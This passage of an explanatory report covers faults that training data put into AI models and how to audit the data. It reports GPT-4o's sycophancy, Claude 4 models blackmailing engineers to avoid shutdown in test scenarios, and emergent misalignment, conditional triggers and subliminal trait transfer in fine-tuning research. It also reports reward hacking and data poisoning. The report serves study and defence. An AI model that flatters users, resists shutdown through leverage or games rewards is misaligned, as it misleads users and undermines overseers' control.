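People use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for almost any subject, so there is no operational design domain to compare the training data with, as Khlaaf argued.

The training data are also too large for a person to read. The main part of training for the models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At three words to every four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 2,900 years to read them all. These were research models, not meant to compete with commercial ones.

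Language models are trained in several stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate a smaller set of good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A fault can enter at any stage, and later stages may hide it without removing it.

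### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

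An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w, the total is:

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user score

The frank answer scores higher when w is below 0.4, and the flattering one scores higher when w is above 0.4. The flattering answer can come out ahead even if every rating is accurate. Like medical costs in the health-care algorithm, the ratings are a proxy label. They record whether someone liked an answer at the time, which differs from whether it was good for them.

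OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. But the trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in training, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in it. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems.

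Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when the only evidence was testers' judgment, and planned an early trial for users willing to give feedback.

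OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, attributes the sycophancy to too much reliance on short-term feedback. Neither account describes retraining the model without the user ratings, which would show how much of the fault the ratings caused. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and noted that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

### A habit that spread through reused answers

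After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company eventually traced the increase to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward signal meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During training, however, these mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the personality. The habit probably spread in part because OpenAI reused model-written answers as fine-tuning examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in those examples.

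OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. No test had measured how often the models mentioned goblins. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check that followed.

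### Safety training without agents

Anthropic traced a more serious fault in its Claude 4 models to missing data. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Tests did find this fault during training, but the investigation is useful because the researchers changed the data and measured the result.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that the safety training had a gap because nearly all of it consisted of conversations, while the scenarios made the model an agent that could use software tools. They think the model fell back in that unfamiliar setting on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, including from science fiction in which machines behave badly. The pedestrian detector had a similar problem, with too little fog in its training data, but a language model has a vast amount of other text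 to fall back on.

Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on various extra datasets and averaged its rate of misconduct over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also explain the model's values | 3% |
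| The same approach with nearly three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 1% |

Training on the advice dataset worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and gave better results on a broader assessment of behaviour. Like leakage, training on near-copies of a test can improve the score more than the behaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

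### Flawed code and malicious answers

Fine-tuning data can also change a model's behavior outside the task they cover. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

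The often-quoted rate of such answers, 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. A fairer estimate is the 6% that *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports for 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The second control suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

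Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also produced misalignment by training models on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, while training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer would be more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

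Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to write as many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to provide insecure code without a warning, so fine-tuning on such code can reduce the model's error by strengthening that character, along with its other habits. The researchers found an internal feature that was most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

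In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this account. Before fine-tuning, they used the model's internal representation to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the flawed examples. Closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice roughly halved the effect.

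These results are evidence against the idea that the whole model turns evil. They are weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues' explanation, because a malicious character could be more active on prompts that resemble the flawed data. The steering experiments are still good evidence that a feature for such a character helps cause the behaviour, but a prompt's distance from the flawed data better predicts where the behaviour will appear.

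Not every model is susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in all four models tested, but the two whose sizes are public also have more than 200 billion parameters.

The malicious answers also appeared late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided them in five of seven cases by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of the skill the model was supposed to learn. To know when to stop, a developer needs a test that detects the problem, and the usual tests often miss it.

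### Misconduct that ordinary questions don't reveal

Because real training sets contain mostly harmless data, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations for *Conditional misalignment*. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when the researchers asked for answers as Python strings, which resembled the training examples. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate for Python-string answers was still 22.3%, and some misconduct remained even when insecure code made up 5%.

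They got a similar result by training a version of GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were safe. The model gave malicious answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. A tester would have to think of asking about fishing to find this fault.

These experiments suggest that the standard questions Wang and colleagues used could have missed some misconduct. Malicious answers appeared in their tests only when the training data contained 75% insecure code or 25% bad health advice, but the internal feature they had identified was already more active at 5%. They also reported that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers, but Dubiński and colleagues gave their models up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and prompts that resembled code still brought the misconduct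 back. The control that had seemed reassuring, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for teaching purposes, also misbehaved when the prompt mentioned such a purpose.

All these researchers used deliberately bad data, so their rates do not show how often accidental errors have this effect in commercial models.

### Traits in data that look unrelated

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it, unlike insecure code or a poisoned recipe, which a reviewer could in principle spot. They called this subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything other than numbers from its output and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal when asked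 for its own. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the trait did not. The researchers also transmitted misalignment this way, and they transmitted traits through code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per student. Their most extreme result came from a teacher told to admire Donald Trump. Its student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Other researchers have passed on more than preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of better letter counting, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and a tendency to cheat on tasks, though small changes in the set-up could prevent it.

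Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same parameters. Giving the teacher a trait shifts its parameters slightly, which affects all its output, including the numbers. When the student is trained to reproduce those numbers from the same starting point, its parameters move in a similar direction, so it acquires the trait too. Training a model with different starting parameters on the same numbers would generally produce a different shift.

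Students pick up a teacher's trait much more readily when both start from the same model, but a shared start isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students from small models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed the trait more strongly than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point.

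The effect can also disappear for other reasons:

- **The fine-tuning method.** Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the trait faded if the addition was too small or too large, and vanished if they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did get a transfer by training all the parameters of a small model, so that method is no guarantee.
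- **The system prompt.** One of Nief and colleagues' students named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in fine-tuning. With no system prompt it did so in 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before fine-tuning. A release test with the wrong prompt would therefore have missed the trait.
- **Changes to the data.** Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). But some of it can survive. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number, and still got 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.
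- **The model.** van der Weijden and colleagues saw almost no effect in Ministral 8B, a French model, and don't know why.

### Audits that only read the content

An auditor who read every number list in these experiments would find nothing wrong. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists by a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary lists, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. That figure applies to single lists. Across thousands of lists, the auditor might still detect a slight difference in how often certain numbers occur, but would need clean data from the same model for comparison.

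Language models can also pick up a trait from ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned a teacher model's preference from its faithful paraphrases. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was about something else, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. Paraphrasing is therefore a poor safeguard if the paraphrasing model has the unwanted trait.

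Developers need to know where their data came from as well as what it contains. If another model wrote the data, they can test that model for unwanted traits, and take particular care if both models derive from the same earlier model. A record of the data's sources would also have helped OpenAI identify fine-tuning examples from models with the goblin habit. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that detects hidden traits and prevents their transfer without harming task performance, but the experiments used only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

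Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its Claude Mythos Preview model, acknowledges that some faults in the data used after pretraining are not visible. Each example may look harmless even when the collection is unbalanced, for instance with too many refusals and too few helpful answers. Reviewers can also miss visible faults. Anthropic checked its reinforcement-learning tasks for ways to earn a reward by cheating and fixed many, but trained on some that it had missed. It also couldn't fully rule out tampering with the data. Research in 2025 found that roughly the same small number of corrupted documents can affect models of different sizes, so even a tiny share of bad data is not necessarily safe.

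### Filtering data before training

Filtering works best when developers can name what they want to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents because it discarded less of the useful text. The method became more effective as models grew, and in the largest ones it set back medical learning as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. Some filtering errors did little harm if pretraining was long enough.

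*Deep Ignorance* filtered hazardous biology out of the training data of models that anyone can download and retrain, and found that this made the safeguards harder to undo. Its filters first searched for suspicious terms and then, in one version, passed the flagged documents to a classifier. That version removed about 5% of the documents used in the final phase of pretraining. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, which is reasonable for weapons but would discard a lot of useful text on subjects that most users need.

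Removing text only because it seems low-quality is harder to justify. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) found that large models with enough training tolerated low-quality text and even benefited from it. They studied how well models learn in general, so their result doesn't conflict with removing text about a dangerous subject.

Filtering is less reliable in fine-tuning, where apparently harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. *DataShield* (2026) describes removing the riskiest 20% of examples from two ordinary instruction datasets. Models trained on the remaining examples complied with fewer harmful requests than models trained on the full sets, but some were still much less safe than before fine-tuning. The same dataset badly damaged one model's safety and left another's almost unchanged, so a developer can't judge a dataset without testing the model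 to be trained on it.

Commercial filters may have narrower aims. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal information from pretraining data, but leaves detection of specific harms for later. Filters like these would not have prevented the GPT-4o failure, because a thumbs-up for a flattering answer is neither offensive nor false.

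## Auditing the data before release

A data audit compares a dataset with something outside it, such as the conditions in which the model will be used, a new set of labels or the finished model's mistakes.

For the pedestrian detector, an audit could have eight steps:

| Step | Input | Action | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the conditions | The stated operational design domain | Split it into factors such as weather and light, with a few values each | A list of conditions |
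| 2. Count | The list and the tagged images | Count independent examples of each combination | A coverage table |
| 3. Trace sources | Collection records and labelling instructions | Find out who filmed what, and what they left out | A record of sources and exclusions |
| 4. Check labels | A random sample from each important condition | Label the images again and compare | An error rate with a margin |
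| 5. Look for copies | Training and test images | Compare drives, dates and image fingerprints | A test set without copies |
| 6. Test each slice | The trained detector and the test set | Measure the miss rate in each condition | A list of weak slices |
| 7. Test elsewhere | Images from a new town or a later season | Repeat the test without retraining | The gap between familiar and new data |
| 8. Decide | The results, and limits set in advance | Compare them | Release, a narrower domain or more data |

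### From a domain to a coverage table

The company defines its domain as every public road in the region, which is too vague for anyone to count what it contains. Carmakers often break down such descriptions with the classification tree method, in which engineers split the domain into factors and each factor into values. However, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that a complex domain needs something more general than a tree.

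Suppose the company chooses five weather types, four light levels, three road types and four distance bands, which make 240 combinations, or cells. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% in each cell takes 299 independent cases without a miss, or 71,760 cases across all the cells. A crew that filmed one new pedestrian a minute would need about 1,200 hours, all of it in the right weather and light.

Even a detector that missed only 0.1% of pedestrians in every cell would have a 26% chance of missing at least one in 299 cases, so it would fail in about 62 of the 240 cells by chance. The company would then have to collect more cases for those cells.

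The training data have no such target, but the company can at least check which combinations they lack. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure for this, called set difference combinatorial coverage. If S is the set of combinations in the training data and T the set that cars meet on the road, the measure is the share of T that is missing from S:

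|T \ S| / |T|

If recordings from the road include 210 of the 240 cells and the training data lack 42 of those, the result is 20%. A result of zero means the training data include every combination seen on the road, though perhaps only once. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a finding that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model.

### Reducing the work

Testers can shrink the test by requiring enough cases for every pair of conditions, such as dense fog with an unlit road, instead of every combination of four. The 240 cells contain 95 such pairs. With 25 cases in each cell, the test needs 6,000 cases, a twelfth of the original number, and every pair gets at least 300.

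The argument for this comes from ordinary software. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), testers can find more than 90% of software failures by trying combinations of two to four inputs. That figure may not hold for neural networks. Also, 25 cases without a miss in a single cell rule out only miss rates above 11%, so the detector could pass every pair and still do badly with distant pedestrians on unlit country roads in dense fog.

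The company could also set priorities by risk:

| Priority | Cells | Miss rate to rule out | Clean cases per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | Above 1% | 299 | 11,960 |
| Medium | 100 | Above 5% | 59 | 5,900 |
| Low | 100 | Above 10% | 29 | 2,900 |
| All | 240 | | | 20,760 |

This cuts the work by 71% but increases the risk to people in the low-priority cells, which will mostly be the rare ones. If those cells make up 2% of driving, a 10% miss rate in all of them would add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate. But a pedestrian in one of them would be ten times as likely to go undetected as the limit for high-priority cells allows.

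### Sources and exclusions

A coverage table can't show why examples are missing. Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for documenting this, the datasheet, in which creators state why they made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and which uses they advise against. The pedestrian company's datasheet might show that its drivers stayed at the depot whenever visibility fell below 100 metres. If so, buying more footage from the same drivers wouldn't fill the gap.

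Labelling instructions can exclude people from a dataset. The makers of KITTI, a widely used set of German street scenes, marked some areas of their images as "don't care" and left the objects there unlabelled. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had people search 1,497 of the images again. The original labels included 896 pedestrians. The new search found 42 more when counting only large, unmistakable people outside the excluded areas, and 683 more when counting everybody visible. KITTI's labels are therefore either nearly complete or badly incomplete, depending on whether the system has to detect small and distant people.

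Datasheets work only if someone fills them in. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers, who often work on several projects at once, treat such documentation as time-consuming and optional. They also report a lack of standard measures of dataset quality.

The international standard ISO/IEC 5259 partly fills that gap. It defines measures of data quality for machine learning, such as completeness, balance and representativeness, and describes how an organisation should manage data quality, but it leaves users to set their own pass thresholds. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for more in its guidance on machine learning. A company seeking approval should define the component's operational design domain, write requirements for its data, show that the data are complete and representative of that domain, and keep the test data independent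 of the training data. An aircraft maker following this guidance would have to do much of steps 1 to 5, but it would still have to justify its own thresholds.

### Rechecking labels

To estimate a label error rate p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a labelling error rate near 3% to within one percentage point, an auditor needs a random sample of 1,118 images, almost regardless of the dataset's size. But such a sample from the company's collection would include only about two images with fog, so the auditor has to sample fog separately. If labellers overlook around 60% of faint pedestrians, a sample of 93 such pedestrians is enough to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points.

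The auditor also has to search whole images, because checking existing boxes can't reveal a person who was never given one. In their KITTI study, Penquitt and colleagues asked several people to mark every human and then had at least 11 others judge each box. Their best labels took nearly four minutes of human time per pedestrian. At that rate, 1,118 pedestrians would take about 71 hours, and a million would take about 63,000. Almost any company can therefore afford a label audit, even if it can't afford to relabel everything.

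Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling added more mistakes than it removed. Asking 11 people the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?" took 38 seconds per box but introduced several hundred new errors.

As in Northcutt and colleagues' check, software can direct people to suspect labels, here by comparing them with a detector's output. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, tested such methods on real errors in four well-known datasets, after earlier work had relied mostly on artificial ones:

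| Dataset | Visible objects missing from the original labels | Label errors the best method found | Its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 62% | 57% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 54% | 37% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 51% | 38% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 44% | 28% |

The simplest method performed best. It lists every object that the detector reports but the labels omit, ranked by the detector's confidence. Three purpose-built tools did worse on all four datasets.

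These methods can't flag an unlabelled person whom the detector misses, which is a serious weakness in fog. If the company used its own detector, trained on labels that omit faint pedestrians, the audit would overstate the accuracy of the labels in fog. The company should use a different detector and still have people search a random sample of foggy images by eye.

The reviewers can be biased too. When Penquitt and colleagues suggested an answer to annotators, the annotators became more likely to choose it, by an average of 17 percentage points for kitchen objects, but there was no such effect for KITTI's street scenes. Auditors can avoid this bias by hiding the original label from reviewers.

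Correcting labels can change a test result considerably. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 for precision against those labels and 27.3 against the more complete ones. Much of that drop presumably comes from objects that KITTI's makers chose to leave unlabeled, which the detector had learned to ignore. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the same type of detector's score fell only from 52.4 to 47.2.

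### Copies in the test set

Splitting the data by whole drives prevents most overlap between training and test sets, but the same footage can still end up in both if a company buys it from two suppliers who got it from the same source. To find these copies, an auditor can reduce each image to a short numerical fingerprint that barely changes when someone crops or compresses the image, then look for close matches between the two sets. Comparing 10,000 test images with a million training images takes ten billion comparisons, which is practical for a computer because the fingerprints are short.

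Suppose 40% of the images used to test a pedestrian detector have near-copies in its training set. The detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians in those images and 2% in the rest, so its overall miss rate on the test is 1.4%. That is under the company's limit of 1.5%, but the detector will miss 2% of pedestrians in new images. Removing the near-copies before testing would raise the measured miss rate to 2%, above the limit.

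### Finding weak slices

For conditions on the company's list, step 6 is simple if every image has tags, but few datasets are fully tagged. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to add the tags automatically in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. Their software then searched for combinations of tags with unusually many errors.

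Automatic tags are often wrong, which hides weak slices by mixing other images into them. In one test, an image classifier had to recognise that photographs of celebrities showed a person. It failed on 69% of the women wearing hats, but with CLIP's tags the failure rate appeared to be 38%. The researchers had people check only 60 images per tag to estimate how often the tag was wrong, and correcting for these errors raised the estimated failure rate to 61%.

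This method can find only weaknesses related to the listed conditions. Methods that group images automatically, like the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried, need no list, but their results can be hard to use. One of them is Domino, whose worst group in the same test contained 64% of all the people the classifier had missed. Developers can't tell from such a broad group what data to collect.

Newer tools use language models to propose explanations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, describe a system that works in three stages:

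1. A language model suggests possible weaknesses, such as "bicycle at night". It draws some from general knowledge and others from descriptions of the dataset's images.
2. A vision-language model scores how well each object in the test set fits each suggestion.
3. The software keeps a suggestion only if errors become more common as the fit improves.

The researchers tested the system on 21 weaknesses that experts had identified in object detectors. It made 102 suggestions, of which 74% matched a known weakness, and covered 90% of the known weaknesses. HiBug2, an older tool that combines tags, made 3,666 suggestions, of which 36% matched, and covered 71%. A language model judged the matches, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The task was also cleaner than a real audit, because the researchers had removed all detector errors that didn't belong to one of the known weaknesses.

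In one case, the system found that detectors struggled with bicycles partly hidden by a person. Further training on all the bicycle images in a dataset raised a detector's precision score for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to images that matched this description raised it to 33.6.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that slice discovery depends on what the test data covers. Their system identified cars hidden by trees as a possible weakness but couldn't confirm it because the images included too few such cars. For the same reason, no slice discovery tool could find a failure that occurs in dense fog if the test images show only thin mist.

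### New places and conditions for release

Filling every cell in the coverage table does not remove shortcuts. Suppose the company hires actors to cross a closed road in fog and marks their starting point with an orange cone. The fog cells are now full and every label is correct, but the detector learns to associate a cone in fog with a pedestrian. It would still score very well on a test set from the same closed road.

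Step 7 could expose this, because another town's foggy streets have no such cones. The test images must come from a place, and ideally a camera crew, that contributed nothing to training. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the miss rate from 1% to 2%, the company needs about 2,300 independent pedestrians from each place. It would need fewer to detect a collapse like the one Zech and colleagues saw when they tested their most unbalanced pneumonia models in Indiana. Testing on images from a later season similarly checks whether the training data have gone out of date. Neither test would expose a shortcut that also works in the new place.

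The company should write its conditions for release before it sees any results. For example, it might require that:

- the overall miss rate, weighted by how common each condition is on the road, is at most 1.5%
- every cell meets the limit for its priority
- the label error rate is below 3% in each type of weather
- the miss rate in the new town is no more than half a percentage point above the rate at home.

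A failed audit does not have to prevent release. The company can collect more data and repeat the audit, or it can narrow the stated domain, provided the car then does not rely on the detector outside that domain.

The company needs fresh test images for each attempt, but a detector can still pass by luck. One with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test. If the company tried ten retrained versions that were no better, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%.

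### Audits that changed products and datasets

The best-known audit of commercial AI products, the Gender Shades study, examined outputs, not training data. Joy Buolamwini tested three companies' systems for classifying faces as male or female and found that they did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of such audits, notes that the gaps were larger for skin colour and sex together than for either alone. An audit that counted women and darker-skinned people separately could have missed the worst of the problem.

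Companies responded to public audits by improving on the task that the auditors had tested. *Saving Face* (2020) compared error rates for lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women in several products. The gap was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, which had both released updates after the audits. It was 19.10 points for Clarifai, whose results resembled those in the original study. The comparison doesn't show whether Microsoft and Amazon changed their training data. Both still had large gaps on other tasks, so the audits may have led them to focus on what auditors measure.

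An audit of training data led the non-profit organisation LAION to take down its dataset LAION-5B in December 2023. The dataset was a list of 5.8 billion links to images with captions, which developers had used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The audit, Thiel's (2023) *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

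Random checks would almost certainly have missed this material. Only 1,008 of the 5.8 billion links were bad, so a reviewer who inspected a million random images would have had a 16% chance of seeing at least one. LAION's own filters had also missed these links. For the replacement, LAION (2024) compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images and their web addresses, most of them from child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links. It calls this number an upper bound, but the comparison could find only material that those organisations already knew about. The withdrawal also did not change any model that developers had already trained on the old version.

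Audits have also stopped products before release. Fortune (2023) reported that Google decided in 2022 not to release Imagen, an image generator built on a LAION dataset, after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the data. According to *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025), an internal review at Amazon in 2015 halted a job-applicant screening system that discriminated against women.

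### Who should do the audit

Amazon's review shows that a company's own staff can find serious faults, since they have the data and can question the engineers. But Farley and Lansang point out that internal auditors have no outside standard for what to examine, and the company can choose to publish only the favourable results. It may also prefer not to look for faults at all. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, has said that she most often loses work because lawyers fear their client will learn of a problem it can't fix and then be unable to deny knowing about it.

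Outsiders who work without the company's consent are more independent but may get no access. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertisements, saying that their data collection broke its terms of service. Outsiders could search LAION-5B because LAION had published it. With most commercial products, outsiders can at best test the outputs, as Buolamwini did. Even NHTSA had to send Tesla a formal information request asking how many fog and glare examples its datasets contain.

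A hired auditor gets better access, but the company pays the fee, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to choose lenient tests. The contract may also let the company decide which findings to publish. Farley and Lansang therefore want governments to require audits, set standards for them and oversee the auditors, much as they do for audits of company accounts.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) doubt that fixed standards can keep up with AI. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, they propose permanent boards, with members from industry, government and the public, that would keep revising the rules for audits. They also want auditors to examine how a company collected its data and trained its model, because some tampering with data leaves no visible trace in the finished product. Auditors would report biased or harmful data even if the company has since removed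 them. Otherwise a company could use each audit to find and fix faults that nobody else would learn from.

Companies object that audits would expose trade secrets. Manheim and colleagues accept the concern and suggest that auditors work inside the company under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. They also suggest making the agreements public, so that readers of an audit know what the auditors weren't allowed to mention. Auditors also have a legitimate reason to keep their test images secret, since a company that knows the images can train on them.

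Secrecy is a weak reason to refuse a data audit altogether. An auditor could publish the pedestrian company's coverage table, label error rates and miss rates without releasing any images. LAION complained about the timing of the Stanford findings. It learned of them from journalists a day before publication, and argued that earlier notice would have let it remove the links sooner. An audit standard could require advance notice when publication might help people find dangerous material.

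The cost objection is stronger, but it applies to some checks more than others. Farley and Lansang note that smaller firms, unlike Amazon, can't afford teams of internal auditors. A small firm can afford a datasheet, a search for copies and a check of 1,118 labels. It may not be able to afford to film 71,760 independent cases, and requiring every firm to do so would favour the largest companies. Makers of similar products could share the expense by paying an independent body to film one test set and keep it secret. The body would still have to replace the images regularly, and each maker would still need its own audit of the training data.

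## Detecting after release that conditions no longer match the training data

An audit before release covers only conditions that someone has already recorded. Later, the company may start selling its cars in a foggier region, or electric scooters may become popular. To notice such changes, it has to monitor the pedestrian detector in use. It can judge each image as it arrives, compare batches of images with the development data, or count errors once it learns the right answers:

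| Monitor | Question | Earliest warning | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar-input monitor | Does this image resemble the training images? | Milliseconds after the image | Measurements from the training images |
| Drift monitor | Does this batch have the same mix as the development data? | When the batch is complete | A reference sample |
| Error tracking | Does the detector make more mistakes than before? | When the right answers arrive | Labels for at least some cases |

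### Judging a single image

To build an unfamiliar-input monitor, engineers run the training images through the network and record its internal features. They choose a score, such as the distance between a new image's features and the nearest recorded ones, and set a threshold that few familiar images exceed. In the car, software computes the score for each image and raises an alarm if it exceeds the threshold. Simpler monitors treat low confidence in the network's output as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

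*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that low confidence measures a network's uncertainty about which of its trained labels to choose, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. A network may have low confidence about a half-hidden pedestrian even if its training data included similar images, and high confidence in a wrong label for an image unlike any in that data.

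Such monitors performed poorly on aerial photographs. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* tested six of them on images from a collection the network had not seen in training, where the network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. The monitors' AUC for telling new images from familiar ones was 0.71 to 0.77. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the new images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones. They were fast, taking 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image.

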